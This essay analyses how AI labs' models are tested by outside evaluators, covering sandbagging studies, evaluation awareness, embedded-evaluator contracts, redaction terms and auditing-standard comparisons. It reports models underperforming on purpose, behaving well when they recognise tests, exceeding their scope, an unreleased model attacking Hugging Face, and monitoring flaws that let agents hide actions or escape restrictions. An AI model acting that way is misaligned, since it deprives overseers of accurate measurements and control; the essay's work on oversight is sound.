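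The results may differ because OpenAI had trained Astra on situations like those in its own test, which it built after the attack on Hugging Face. Astra may then have learned to behave well in those situations without becoming more careful in general. Or AISI's simulation may have seemed to give Astra permission to exceed its scope, because its automated reply told the model to use its best judgement. In either case, AISI's 29.2 percent shows that the model sometimes exceeds its scope, and OpenAI's 0 percent doesn't disprove that.

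Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview is the most reassuring case for the auditing rules. The claim would alarm customers and regulators, and an independent body supported it with its own test. Because both found danger, there is little reason to doubt the finding, though Anthropic might gain commercially from a reputation for powerful models.

### Models that hold back

A model can also create an elicitation gap by *sandbagging*, which means concealing its abilities, usually by doing badly on purpose. Improper training could cause this, or a developer could train a model to do it. A future model might also sandbag to avoid extra safeguards.

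*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. A red team at AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models based on Llama 3.3. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, though some had odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A separate blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

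In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two correctly, while random guessing would have been right about half the time.

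In the same study, fine-tuning on one correct answer from the test itself restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so it didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers, but a higher valid score is still useful to an auditor who cares more about what a model can do than whether it was sandbagging. Training on examples from other tests didn't help. An auditor using the virology test would therefore need an expert to answer at least one of its questions, and access to train the model.

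The red team trained these models directly to underperform, which may be easier to undo than a strategy a model develops itself. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies one reason why. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model that recognises the test could hide an ability by never trying the successful approach. The developer and the outside auditor would then both report low scores, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the model lacked the ability.

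Evaluation awareness has a similar effect on tests of behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that some models search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reason about what the grader wants. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *r* of them. If its true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, testers will observe

*p* × (1 − *r*).

With an observed misbehaviour rate of 2 percent, the true rate would be 2.5 percent if the model recognised a fifth of the tests and 20 percent if it recognised nine tenths. One hundred tests without misbehaviour would normally put a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 3 percent on the true rate. If the model recognises nine tenths of the tests, the limit rises to about 30 percent. Testers may underestimate the share of tests the model recognises if they estimate it from the model's written reasoning.

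This weakens both the developer's tests and the auditor's, but perhaps not equally. The developer can compare its test results with records of ordinary use, in which the model had less reason to suspect a test. But an auditor's tests may be less familiar to a model trained in the developer's own test environments. O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators a standard level of access, and strengthening safeguards after release. Stronger safeguards would help even if testing doesn't improve.

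### Four views on who should run the tests

Supporters of independent testing can make their case without claiming that outsiders are better at elicitation. Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries, and want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating the ones a company has chosen. An outsider may be less skilled, but it has no reason to stop trying when a low score suits the developer. AISI's test of Astra supports their case, since OpenAI's own test had found nothing.

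The main difficulty for an outside auditor is the cost of testing enough configurations to find a system's best performance. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several AI agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to run on a single cybersecurity benchmark, not counting engineers' time. Testing ten configurations at $30,000 each would cost $300,000, which is the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole audit at their lowest assurance level. An auditor with $300,000 for the whole audit will probably test only one or two configurations, and may report a score far below the best the system can achieve.

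Some argue that developers should test their own models because they can usually get the highest scores from them. Developers also have early checkpoints and can stop a dangerous model before anyone outside has seen it. The objection is that outsiders can't see how hard the developer tried. A developer's published numbers can also be unstable. According to The Next Web, Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered metrics. OpenAI's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry a few points of noise, but a change of nearly ten points in a rival's score seems large for that.

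The industry prefers to combine developers' tests with outsiders' tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement internal ones but do not replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply while outsiders bring independence and fresh ideas. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams applying their own methods to early checkpoints of GPT-5 to supplement OpenAI's tests. ARC Prize's use of OpenAI's context management was also a joint test in effect, since OpenAI contributed its knowledge and ARC Prize kept control of the games and the scoring.

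Joint testing could answer much of this question if the auditor tests alone before getting the developer's help. Suppose a model scores 45 when the auditor works alone and 62 with the developer's best prompts and settings. Reporting both numbers shows readers that 17 points depended on the developer's help. If the help raises the score only to 46, the auditor can compare the harness it was given with the one the developer uses for commercial benchmarks, to check whether the developer withheld its best methods. Letting the developer comment on a draft is also useful, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors. Developers can spot problems in an auditor's setup, as OpenAI did when it noticed what ARC Prize's harness was deleting.

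The joint arrangement is weakest when the results disagree. If outside tests are only a supplement, a company whose own tests gave a score of 45 could learn that an outsider got 55 and still base its release decision on the 45. Under the lower-bound argument, it should use the 55 unless it can show that the outsider's score was inflated. A company could commit to this rule in its safety policy before testing starts.

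Advocates of embedding evaluators inside the company think all of these arrangements focus too much on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face came from a model still in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and a virology test score can't reveal those.

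The best evidence that an auditor's tests can beat the developer's comes from a three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026 by two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security restrictions. OpenAI's staff knew the system better, but the researchers still found problems that were new to the company. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers had not checked the fixes.

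However, working inside a company doesn't automatically make an evaluator better at eliciting dangerous abilities. An embedded evaluator without a fine-tuning budget could get a score of 45 from a model capable of 70. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes building each evaluation around a developer's safety claim, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute. To test a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, the evaluator would need the developer's harness, a version of the model it can train, and enough time to try to beat the developer's score.

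## How contract terms limit what embedded evaluators can see and publish

An embedded evaluator works under a contract with the company it assesses. If the evaluator wants to check that the company's monitors covered every copy of its models in October, the contract could let the company limit the work to one model, supply the records for September instead, choose the three engineers who may answer questions, and remove a table of gaps from the published report. The report could then be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers knowing almost nothing about monitoring coverage in October.

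The first three restrictions reduce what the evaluator knows, and the last stops readers from checking what the evaluator learned. Companies have reasons for both kinds. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. For example, the code that rewards a model during training is valuable to rivals, and an evaluator would check that code to see whether it rewards hiding mistakes.

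### The arrangements of late 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it is building three tiers of access for evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

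OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Staff contact | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Ongoing | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Narrow categories; METR may dispute a redaction publicly | Yes, without approval |
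| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | One review | Unclear | Part of the approval | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest others | Confidential information, including evidence | Two reports, after redaction |
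| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their reasoning text, selected alignment tests, many transcripts | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, except results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction |
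| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internals of models during training | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Some findings |

METR appears twice, on different terms, so readers can't tell from its name on a report how much it saw. At OpenAI it can set its own priorities, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The two organisations had only a preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

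The new terms are still better than those METR and Redwood Research had when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed a sentence or a whole finding.

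Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only on released models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This exclusion could matter a great deal, because an unreleased model drove the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests worked on the released models and failed on the internal one, its public report could include only the first finding. The complete report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority would know about the failure even though the public would not.

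### Redacting the evidence behind a conclusion

The Apollo terms come from a public thread quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

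If Apollo finds that training rewarded a model for concealing errors, OpenAI can't remove the finding just because it looks bad, but it can ask Apollo to remove the reward code, the examples and perhaps how often the behaviour occurred. If Apollo did so, a reader would know that the problem exists but not whether it affected one training task in ten thousand or one in ten, and would have to accept Apollo's judgement of how serious it is. That may be reasonable if Apollo is competent and careful, but the reader can't examine the evidence.

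The protection also depends on the developer's motive, which outsiders can't observe. A developer that wants to hide something can usually cite confidentiality instead, since most internal evidence is confidential. Even honest redaction can bias a report. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence that support the developer's claim, mostly overall scores, and ten that count against it, mostly descriptions of how a particular training method went wrong. The developer asks the evaluator to remove everything that would help a competitor, which takes out two favourable items and six unfavourable ones, so readers see eight items for the claim and four against. Apollo could correct this impression by stating how many items it removed from each side, and its right to explain the effect of redactions probably allows that.

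Redactions can remove a lot even when the evaluator has strong rights, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help its competitors, which does not fit neatly into the categories reported in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists those as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The full list may be longer, and the assessment began before the October announcement, so it may have followed other terms. Readers still learned that material had been redacted and how METR judged the effect.

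### Publishing what employees say

Under the second clause, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. There are three possible outcomes.

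| What happens next | What Apollo can publish | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs | The gap | Evidence that Apollo examined itself |
| OpenAI attests to the gap | The gap, as OpenAI confirmed it | A written representation, against the company's interest |
| Neither | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits the conclusions | Almost nothing about the monitor |

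Part of this clause is ordinary good practice, since an engineer can misremember which weekend something happened. A requirement to look for the logs should make the published report more accurate, and it protects OpenAI from rumours.

Under ISA 500, an employee's admission can count for more than a reassurance, but Apollo's clause requires the same corroboration for both. Interviews are most needed for facts that nobody wrote down, so logs to corroborate them may not exist. If logs do exist, they may fall outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and Apollo can't look for them without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI then controls both ways of publishing the fact.

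A refusal to attest is still evidence, as a refused representation is under ISA 500. A single refusal is weak evidence, because the engineer may have been wrong and OpenAI right not to sign. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had attested to 13 of 14 statements, a reader could reasonably attribute the one refusal to a mistake or a sensitive detail. Nine refusals out of 14 would suggest that the staff and the company disagree about what happened. Apollo would help readers by publishing these counts and, if the contract allows, the topic of each refused statement.

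### What critics object to, and what the companies reply

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Most critics measure the pilots against that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise.

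Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the assessors' lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. She also said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without the messages, an assessor who reads a committee's minutes may never learn that two people disagreed and a manager overruled them.

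If an OpenAI employee who is not on the list of approved contacts approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unlisted employee therefore can't use Apollo to report a problem privately. Anthropic, by contrast, says it encourages its staff to share information with METR. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews.

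OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Letting assessors ask for other employees is a real concession, though OpenAI still decides each request. Its point about missing standards is weaker, because Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier.

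Mother Jones argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but most of the terms it describes also appear in the assessors' own announcements.

The dispute intensified after OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. All three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. The circumstances of the dismissals are disputed, and the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for helping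 evaluators. But they could affect the evidence, because employees who believe a colleague was fired for being candid will probably tell assessors less.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticizes Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. But John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

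Krell's objection is strongest for rare events. Six people who each work 46 weeks of 40 hours have 11,040 hours a year. If they spent half of that reading transcripts at ten minutes each, they would read about 33,000, or roughly one in 14,500 of the about 481 million covered by Anthropic's own search for security incidents. A random sample of 33,000 is enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs. But if the team found nothing harmful in it, the whole collection could still contain about 44,000 harmful transcripts. METR would therefore have to use AI models for the search, and it knows from the Hugging Face investigation how unreliable they can be.

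### Who pays and who chooses

Companies pay their own financial auditors. To reduce this conflict of interest, rules restrict auditors' other dealings with their clients and, for US public companies, require that a committee of the board, not the managers whose accounts are being audited, hire the auditor.

Several of the AI evaluators take no fees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it easier for METR to refuse unacceptable terms. Donors may have their own views about AI risk, so an auditor weighing METR's work should consider a possible bias towards alarming findings as well as the more obvious bias towards keeping its access.

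Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but accountants would regard a possible takeover by the audited company as a serious conflict of interest.

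Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. One of the pilot's four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, so Apollo may partly be judging methods that it helped to test, which accountants call a self-review threat. The earlier work also means that Apollo knows where to look for problems.

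The companies choose the evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, since a developer doesn't want its training methods to reach a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and contractual cooling-off periods to prevent this. Accounting uses cooling-off periods to keep auditors from going easy on a client they hope will hire them. In the United States, a firm can't audit a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. AI evaluators probably need both kinds of cooling-off period, since their staff could move to the company they assessed as easily as to a rival.

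### How a financial auditor would report these limits

Accountants call anything that prevents an auditor from getting necessary evidence a *scope limitation*. The international standard is ISA 705, and the PCAOB's is AS 3105. The auditor first tries to get the evidence another way. If that fails, the opinion under ISA 705 depends on the possible effects of the missing evidence. If they are material but confined to one area, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which approves the accounts except for that area. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a *disclaimer* and gives no opinion.

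Auditing standards are stricter when the client restricts the audit. Under ISA 705, the auditor asks management to lift the restriction and, if management refuses, tells the board. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and legal. Under AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. An auditor who disclaims must not describe the procedures they carried out, because a list of completed work might distract readers from the lack of an opinion.

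Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, shows how the rules would apply.

| Hypothetical restriction | Opinion on the claim |
|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses an interview, but dated files answer the same question | No effect |
| OpenAI withholds the records of one small internal tool | Qualified: the claim holds except, possibly, for that tool |
| OpenAI withholds the records of half of all internal use | None |
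| OpenAI supplies everything, then redacts the evidence from the public report | No effect on the opinion, but readers can't check it |

The arrangement in the last row is closer to normal accounting practice than it looks. Shareholders never see an accounting firm's records of its evidence. They rely on the firm's opinion because the firm needs a licence, can face lawsuits and has to show its files to PCAOB inspectors. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector. Transluce plans to give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which would add a second reader, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. A rival evaluator with permission to read the unredacted file would be a better check.

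Financial auditors normally refuse an engagement if they know in advance that the client's restrictions will prevent them from giving any opinion. AI evaluators have accepted limits in advance, and they should narrow their claims to match. Transluce could report on OpenAI's tests of released models and give no opinion on internal ones. It has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, much like the paragraph in which an accountant explains a qualified opinion. But nothing in accounting would let an evaluator with a narrow scope publish a broad reassurance and mention the restrictions only in an appendix.

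### What the law requires

Most of these terms are voluntary. OpenAI links its pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is not legally enforceable, so an evaluator couldn't use it to force a company to hand over records.

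Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It requires large frontier developers to describe in a public framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The provision, which Charnock and colleagues quote, calls for an audit of compliance with that part of the law, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could presumably pass. The audit would still be useful for checking claims about what a company did, such as a claim that it ran the tests it had promised.

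Signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code makes exceptions, for example when a company has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The requirement covers tests of models, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements also cover monitoring systems and staff.

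In its 2025 version, California's SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection in injury lawsuits for developers that earned a certificate. This would give developers a reason to open their records, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct. The agency could eventually do for AI auditing part of what inspectors do for accounting.

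Bank examiners, with whom Anthropic compared METR's team, have very different powers. A national bank in the United States can't choose its federal examiners or negotiate what they may read, and the law allows them to question its officers under oath. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns at AI companies to reach a government body if other mechanisms have failed.

For now, a lawsuit may give access to more of a developer's records than an assessment does. California sued OpenAI the week of its November announcement, citing the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. If the case proceeds, the court can order the company to hand over relevant internal messages, including the Slack conversations that its embedded assessors aren't allowed to read.
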